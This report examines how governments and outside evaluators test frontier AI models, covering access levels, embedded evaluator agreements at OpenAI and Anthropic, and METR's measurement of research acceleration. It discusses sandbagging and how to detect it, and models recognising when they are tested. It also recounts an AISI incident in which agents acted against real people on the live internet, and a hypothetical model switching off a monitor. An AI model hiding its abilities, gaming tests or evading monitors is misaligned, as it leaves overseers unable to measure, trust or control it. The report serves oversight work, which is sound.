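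The questions have to be new to the model and no harder than the originals. The tester can check their difficulty by giving both sets to an older public model, which should score about the same on each. New questions are expensive because experts have to write them and keep them secret. Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, built one such set with the American centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions, on which the best models score about 67%. With that many questions, a 10-point gap would be more than five standard errors. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could record the questions, and the next model might learn from them.

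A government score clearly below the developer's doesn't prove that the developer lied, since the software the government used to run the model on the tasks may be worse. A higher government score is easier to interpret. If a company reports that its model solves 20% of a set of dangerous tasks and AISI gets it to solve 50%, the model can do more than the company reported, even if AISI's software was worse.

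### Three levels of access

How much testers can learn depends on what the developer lets them do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. It defines three Access Levels (ALs), which describe what testers receive rather than how confident they can be in the result.

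| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers can also train the model on their own data and see some internals, such as the probability of each possible token | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: testers can view and alter all the internal calculations, and train the model in any way they choose | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

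Black-box access can reveal more than the name suggests, because it can include a helpful-only version of the model, earlier checkpoints and the model's written reasoning. The reasoning may show whether the model failed a task because it could not do it or because it refused. Grey-box access allows more precise measurement. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%, the tester can read that number directly instead of estimating it from a hundred answers. Training the model on the dangerous task also gives a more reliable upper limit on its abilities than prompting does.

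The information a developer gives a tester can be as simple as a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. With the full internal reports, a tester could also look for subjects the company had never tested.

Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets, because the internal values that help a tester can also help someone work out the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually manage this risk, for instance by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts with an audit trail.

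Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers resist longer tests because testing can delay a launch. That objection is weak for a model with no launch date, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more time with an internal model than with a commercial one.

### How a capable model can pass

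A developer might submit a weaker checkpoint than the one its staff use. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show how much this could matter. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, a month after the first test, a newer checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to solve. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still occur by chance 37% of the time, so the second simulation is an important part of the evidence that the model had improved. Anthropic evidently let AISI test the newer checkpoint, but another company could have withheld it. Proving which checkpoint the staff use requires evidence from the chips.

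Poor elicitation is probably a more common problem than a dishonest submission. AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at the 32-step attack, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. Older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest improve steeply after the first million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A tester who kept using a token budget that was adequate for GPT-4o would therefore increasingly underestimate newer models.

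If a model is sandbagging, a larger budget may not help. A tester with grey-box access can briefly train the model on correct solutions to a few of the tasks. A model that lacks the skill should improve slowly, whereas one that was hiding it may jump to a high score at once. The test is not conclusive, because an honest model that had misunderstood what the tester wanted may also improve quickly. In a 2025 exercise, AISI compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

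Models can also recognise when they are being tested. AISI named this as the main limitation of its results on Astra's supply-chain attacks, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation in its own alignment tests of Astra. Disguising a test is difficult. When AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform, the agent named the institute, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or perform unusually badly, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

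Short deadlines make all of these problems worse. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost 43 hours. In a week, a team could run many attempts in parallel, but if it waited for each run to finish before changing its harness, it could try only three versions.

### Whether a test can show that a model is safe

All the government tests described above are behavioural, meaning they judge a model by what it does when given a task. There is a serious argument that such tests can't verify the claims governments most want to check, for example that a model will never help with an attack or contains no hidden behaviour. These claims cover every possible input, and testers can try only a tiny fraction. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ such phrases, and a billion tests would cover one in 100 billion of them.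 Charnock and colleagues cite research in which black-box methods proved unreliable at finding such hidden behaviours.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges limits to its testing. It describes its Zero Energy results as the models' minimum capabilities, and it calls the problem of spotting kinds of failure that earlier models never showed "an urgent and open technical question". Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, makes a modest case for testing in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describing the institute's job as being to "cut through speculation with rigorous science".

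The testers seem right that testing can confirm a model's capabilities, and the critics seem right that it can't confirm promises of safety. One complete run was enough to show that Mythos Preview could carry out the 32-step attack, but ten failures would not have shown that it couldn't. White-box access makes safety claims easier to check, because testers can look for hidden behaviour inside the model instead of guessing the phrase that triggers it. But nobody can yet do this reliably enough to certify that a model has no hidden behaviour.

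### Staff, secrecy and goodwill

Running the model is often the cheapest part of a test. A dozen median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy simulation would cost about $2,000 in tokens, but AISI spent five months building the simulation, and the first Astra models it tested completed it. An institute therefore needs enough specialists to keep replacing its tests. When Scale AI announced its partnership with the American institute in 2025, it argued that in-house government testing was too costly and slow to meet demand. Scale sells testing, so it had an interest in making that argument. Its proposal would also have let developers choose whether to share their results with the government, which would have made the results nearly useless for catching a developer that understated its model's capabilities.

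PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that the American centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and that its staff now report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which appears to draw on the same reporting, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, has no permanent director and receives only $10 million a year. A government that wants its developers to beat foreign rivals may not welcome an alarming result about one of them, and an office that answers to its political leaders would find it harder to publish such a result.

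Some secrecy is justified because published questions soon stop being a fair test, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. But if both the method and the result are secret, outsiders have to trust the government as well as the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

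Testing without safeguards is also risky. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of the task's 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A developer could reasonably cite such an incident when refusing a test, so a testing institute has to be at least as careful as the companies it examines.

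Developers can also refuse testing without giving a reason, since neither CAISI nor AISI can force them to hand over a model. A tester that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the next model. Companies do have reasons to cooperate, because a government test can reveal flaws they missed and lend credibility to their claims. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems and for a stronger CAISI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI is also opening its laboratories to four private evaluators for longer studies.

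These incentives are weakest for a company that has an unusually strong model, no plans to sell it and a reason to keep it secret. A testing institute could still discourage refusals by publishing a register of the models it asked to test, the access it received and the number of days it had. Regulators could then see which developers had refused, and the register would not disclose test questions or attack methods.

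## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and so might notice if staff are using a better model than the one submitted for government testing. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let such evaluators in, and two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms of these agreements fall well short of OpenAI's promise. The organisations will also mainly study whether OpenAI's models behave as intended, rather than how capable they are.

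### What an evaluator can learn on site

The easiest thing to check in person is probably which models the staff use. Researchers pick a model from a menu in their coding tool, or name one when they send a job to the cluster, so an evaluator sitting beside them can compare those names with the developer's declared list. Usage logs are better because they also cover the weeks before the evaluator arrived. An unfamiliar name may be a code name for a listed model. The evaluator can check this by comparing the fingerprints of the two weights files.

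Evaluators with access to internal systems can also follow an unexpected lead much faster. Suppose the logs show that 40 researchers stopped using a model called "Heron" the week before the visit. A remote evaluator would have to ask the company about Heron, which would reveal to managers what the evaluator had noticed, and then wait for a reply. An evaluator on site could look up which training run produced Heron, read what its users wrote about it, and then ask one of the 40 why they stopped.

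Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. A test of the finished model can't show, for example, whether staff saw a warning and ignored it. In July, Apollo had proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs.

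The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests one visit is rarely enough. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Even then, the three researchers had more material than they could read. Mother Jones reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

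### How an inspection would differ from a visit

Today the developer decides when outside evaluators come in and how much they see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leaves both decisions to the developer in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which recommends choosing the timing and depth most likely to produce useful results. Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries.

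Outside evaluators currently get short notice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that they often learn only 10 to 14 days before a release that they can test the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

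An inspector could instead arrive with a day's notice or none, leaving managers little or no time to brief staff before interviews. Surprise matters little for logs that software has already written.

An invited evaluator also has no remedy if the company refuses a request, whereas a regulator could fine the company or go to court. The EU comes closest to having this power, at least for models on its market.

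The most important difference between an evaluator and an inspector, for a completeness claim, may be scope. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. An evaluator confirming a claim about one model has little reason to look for another. An inspector could trace Heron to a different team or a subsidiary, even if the visit began as a check on something else.

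A regulator would also decide what to publish, subject to confidentiality law, whereas invited evaluators have to negotiate this with the company. The public wouldn't necessarily learn more, though. The American testing centre has reportedly stopped publishing its assessments, while METR still publishes long reports.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same that day (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

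Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Under one of its four measures, the companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord doesn't specify how these reviews should work, so a company might comply by paying a firm to spend a week reading its written policies.

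The companies became more cautious when negotiating contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. Its first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could hold back Faculty's report, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

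OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies the calculations inside models). According to ITPro, OpenAI promised "deep access" to internal models and systems and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

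The evaluators themselves published the most detailed terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, adds some details about Apollo's access. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model does what its developer intends, and "subversion" means a model's attempt to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control.

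| Assessor and subject | What it sees | Time | Staff it may speak to | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: subversion | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning | Six people for four months | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two public reports; OpenAI may have confidential material removed, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
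| METR: alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Not stated | Not stated | Findings published after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models and safety documents that OpenAI approves | Six weeks on site | Researchers OpenAI approves | Findings published after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
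| Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Not stated | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.

If Apollo's six people work full-time, they will spend about 500 working days on the pilot between them, far more than the three who investigated the Hugging Face attack, who had at most 18 days on site. METR can also set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run it is studying.

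None of the four agreements would settle whether OpenAI has an undeclared model. Apollo sees selected models, and Transluce sees approved ones. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but it would need the job logs for every other run to confirm that this one is the largest. An evaluator might still come across a stronger model, for example if an employee mentions it, and Apollo's agreement has a rule for that.

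### What Apollo can publish from a conversation

Apollo can publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement vouching for it. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model tried to switch off a monitor during internal use. That bears on one of the four claims Apollo will assess, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo would first look for the incident in the logs it can see. If the logs for that model are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to what happened.

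If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can report the incident, and OpenAI has endorsed a specific statement that would be hard to explain away if it proved false. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and say that this weakens Apollo's conclusion about internal use. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that a model had tried to switch off a monitor.

Some check of this kind is reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But readers can learn something from a refusal only if OpenAI usually agrees to attest. If it attests to 19 facts and declines a twentieth, readers have good reason to wonder about the twentieth, but if it declines all 20 as a matter of policy, they can't tell which refusals matter. Apollo should publish how many attestations it asked for and how many it received.

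The rule on redactions is similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to assess it. Apollo calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

Disagreements seem likely even if both sides act in good faith. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the details of a reward that taught a model to hide its mistakes could be both a valuable secret and the main evidence that training had gone wrong. A regulator could help by reading the full report in confidence and judging whether the hidden evidence supported the published conclusion, and whether OpenAI had removed a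 passage because it was secret or embarrassing.

### Apollo's principles and OpenAI's terms

Six weeks earlier, on 30 September, Apollo Research had published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which it describes as a framework centred on "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". In posts on the days before and after, it asked for access equivalent to an employee's and for deep, persistent access.

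The pilot follows the published framework fairly closely. It assesses four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions, and any questions it couldn't assess.

The access is much further from what Apollo asked for. It lasts four months and covers agreed models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

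METR also received less than it had proposed. In October it wrote that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

### Employee-like access

Critics of the agreements focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation,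 which would probably deter employees with something awkward to report.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. He had been the technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessment teams in many cases.

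OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

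Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, since OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but recognise that they don't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair. The agreements may give the evaluators enough access to assess the particular claims they have taken on, but they don't provide what most people would call employee access.

The lack of Slack access may limit evaluators more than the approved list does. Suppose ten of a company's 2,000 employees know about an undeclared model. If evaluators interview 30 employees chosen at random, they have about a 14% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 30, the chance may be zero. Evaluators would need about 520 random interviews to have a 95% chance. Searching internal messages for model names would be far quicker, and evaluators could use the results to decide whom to interview.

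OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect its messages, some of which will contain legal advice or personal matters. It could let evaluators choose the search terms, have software return only the matching messages, and have an independent lawyer remove anything privileged.

"Employee-like" is also a vague standard, because employees don't all have the same access. A salesperson may know less about an unreleased model than Apollo does, and a secretive company may tell only a small team about its most important project. A regulator should name the access it wants, such as the permissions of a senior researcher on the pretraining team.

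### Secrets and staged visits

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. This fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns how a company made its training twice as efficient could pass it on in a short conversation that nobody would trace.

The companies have discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The second measure would hinder verification less, though it would leave fewer evaluators available to each company. Observers could make interviews much less informative, because people are less candid about their employer's mistakes when a colleague is listening. A company could reduce this problem by letting evaluators hold interviews in private and checking only the material the evaluators want to take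 away.

A company with time to prepare could also stage a visit. It might move a sensitive project to another office, tell staff to use only declared models for the week, or offer its best-prepared people for interviews. The evaluators could compare the share of work each model did during the visit with its share over the previous two months. If a model that had handled 30% of coding requests handled none during the visit, they would want to know why. They should also choose some interviewees and files themselves, and return without much warning. Staging becomes harder to keep up the longer evaluators stay, which is a good reason to prefer a four-month stay to a two-day one.

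### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie warned in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that many assessors were small enough to depend on the companies they examined. They compared this to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. They proposed that AI developers contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, to a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

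Even $10 million would probably cover the kind of continuous audit that Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost several million dollars a year. But keeping evaluators independent may be harder than funding them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free tokens. It has disclosed that needing access to unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

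METR and Redwood, for example, edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Readers therefore can't know how it would have read if METR and Redwood had been certain of being invited back.

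Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take legal mandates. A common fund wouldn't reduce that power much, since an assessor with secure funding would still need a company's permission to enter its building.

Some assessors also have commercial ties. Accenture, which owns Faculty, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as independent verification.

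Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and has disclosed that people working on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Apollo Research doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in a company evaluate it. That rule matters because many qualified people used to work for AI developers and may still own shares they can't yet sell.

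Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude much of the field, which consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A regulator could let former employees advise an inspection team but not lead it, and publish every tie between the team and the company.

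Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate assessors after a set period so that they don't grow too close to one company. But rotation would move people with inside knowledge from one developer to the next, which is what the companies fear most. A waiting period between postings would help, but the longer it lasts, the fewer assessors are available, and few people are qualified to begin with.

The regulator could remove much of the pressure on assessors by choosing the team itself, whatever it decides about money and rotation. It would also have to guarantee the team's next visit before the first report came out, so that the assessors couldn't lose their access for writing a harsh report.

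## METR's 2026 investigation of development speed at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Some of the evidence concerned models that nobody outside the company could use. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

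### What Anthropic had said

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage measures Claude's share of the research, so it would rise if Claude took over a quarter of the projects, even if Claude finished them no sooner than people would have and the pace of progress stayed the same.

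Anthropic made more direct claims about speed elsewhere. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It also gives estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. It put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and at 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae. To check any of these numbers, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic measured, which models it included and which earlier period it used for comparison.

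### What METR could see

METR received test scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and answers. It also saw how much computing power Anthropic used for training, how efficient Anthropic's methods had become, how much code its staff produced, how much the company spent on running AI agents, and what it forecast for a future model. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics agreed beforehand, excluding the most sensitive ones.

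METR called this access unprecedented, but Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. METR also described its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Two Anthropic researchers met the team often, collected data for it, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR thought they probably knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. Their help must have saved weeks, but METR could easily have adopted any mistake or blind spot they had.

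According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous data.

### How Anthropic's capability index works

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can track progress over several years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones pass almost all of them. The index therefore combines many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who sat different exams. In a common form of it, each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a number k for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones:

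expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

Software searches for the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known scores. As an invented example, suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a k of 0.2. A model with a capability of 145 should score about 27%, and one with a capability of 155 about 73%. On a test with a difficulty of 120, both would score above 99%, so that test would be almost useless for telling which was better.

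Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. The method doesn't need a result for every model on every test. Anthropic combined its own results with Epoch AI's public data, but the links between the two sets are sparse, so Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with the public index.

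Questions in internal tests are less likely to have leaked onto the internet and into training data. But outsiders can't repeat these tests, and Anthropic decides which ones to include. If the company had added many tests of the skills its newest models were best at, the index could show an acceleration that a broader set of tests would not. Sample tasks would help METR look for this problem, though a sample chosen by Anthropic might not be typical.

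### Estimating a change of speed

To find out whether progress has sped up, an analyst can plot each leading model's index value against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen moment:

index value = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date in years and T is the date when the lines meet, October 2025. The index rises by b points a year before T and by b + c points a year afterwards. The acceleration is the ratio (b + c) / b. If models gained 14 points a year before October 2025 and 26.6 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

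METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The interval is wide partly because a company produces only a few leading models in a year, so one unusually good or bad model can change the slope of the second line.

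The choice of T also matters, because an analyst who picks the date with the sharpest bend after looking at the chart will find accelerations too easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting several possible curves to older data and checking which best predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, driven by models that reason before they answer. The paper dates from April, so it couldn't confirm what METR found at Anthropic in October.

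The result also depends on how fast progress was before the change. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. That earlier period wasn't slow for the industry, since the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. But METR warned, Infobae reports, that growth in the index from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the true earlier rate in the example were 17 points a year instead of 14, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

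METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the interval reflects only how closely the points follow the lines. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was concerned the acceleration might apply only to "well-specified" tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Progress could be slower on messier work, where a good answer is harder to define.

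### What the unreleased models added

METR's report describes three recent unreleased models. Model 2, which Anthropic had disclosed in August, finished training in July. Model 3 finished in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The report also includes a much older model, "Unreleased 2022". After ChatGPT's release, an Anthropic employee said that the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. "Unreleased 2022" may be that model, though the name alone isn't enough to confirm it. Anthropic has different internal names for all four models.

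METR's figure was 1.9, higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. An example with invented numbers shows how a few models can raise the figure. In it, as before, the index rises by 14 points a year until October 2025.

| Model | Months after October 2025 | Points gained since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public A | 4 | 8 |
| Public B | 6 | 12 |
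| Public C | 8 | 16 |
| Unreleased D | 9 | 20 |
| Unreleased E | 11 | 25 |
| Unreleased F | 12 | 27 |

If the second line has to start at zero in October 2025, its best-fitting slope is the sum of months × points divided by the sum of months squared. For the three public models:

232 / 116 = 2.0 points a month, or 24 a year

That is 1.7 times the earlier rate. For all six models:

1,011 / 462 ≈ 2.19 points a month, or about 26 a year

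That is 1.9 times the earlier rate. The unreleased models strongly affect the slope because they are the latest, and points far from the bend have more influence on the line.

An inspector would have to check that every model's date marks the same event. Suppose the table gives release dates for the public models but the dates when training ended for the unreleased ones, and Anthropic usually waits two months between training and release. For a fair comparison, the inspector would have to move each unreleased model's date two months later. The ratio would then fall to about 1.6, below the figure for the public models alone. METR knew when the unreleased models had finished training, so it was in a good position to avoid this mistake.

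Since 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval, the increase to 1.9 is weak evidence by itself. The unreleased models are more useful for judging whether progress sped up or Claude Mythos was a single jump, after which progress continued at its old speed. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue for the single jump. At the old speed, Model 4 would be about 3.5 points better in the example's units than Model 2, which finished training roughly three months earlier, compared with about 7 points if the speed had doubled. thezvi thinks the internal models on METR's chart rule out the single jump. Three models seem slightly too few to rule it out, but they do make it harder to defend.

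### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown a great deal, but growth at the same rate as before should have kept raising the index at about the same rate. Because better methods can improve a model without more compute, a regulator with only compute records might have missed the acceleration.

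That leaves better training methods, better data, more efficient use of the same chips and extra researchers. AI could have contributed to all of these except the extra researchers. METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae. If progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

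The 80% is a judgement, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved without its models. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet contribute fully autonomously to the most important parts of training, although there were signs that this could soon change. Claude may therefore lead many projects, consistent with Anthropic's 26% figure, while people still lead the most important ones.

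### Why METR discounted the twelvefold figure

In informal polls on Slack, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

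Even accurate answers wouldn't show how much faster the company was moving. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, while planning, meetings and waiting for experiments take as long as before. The researcher then needs 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. The company may speed up by less than that if researchers who finish their code sooner end up waiting for the same chips.

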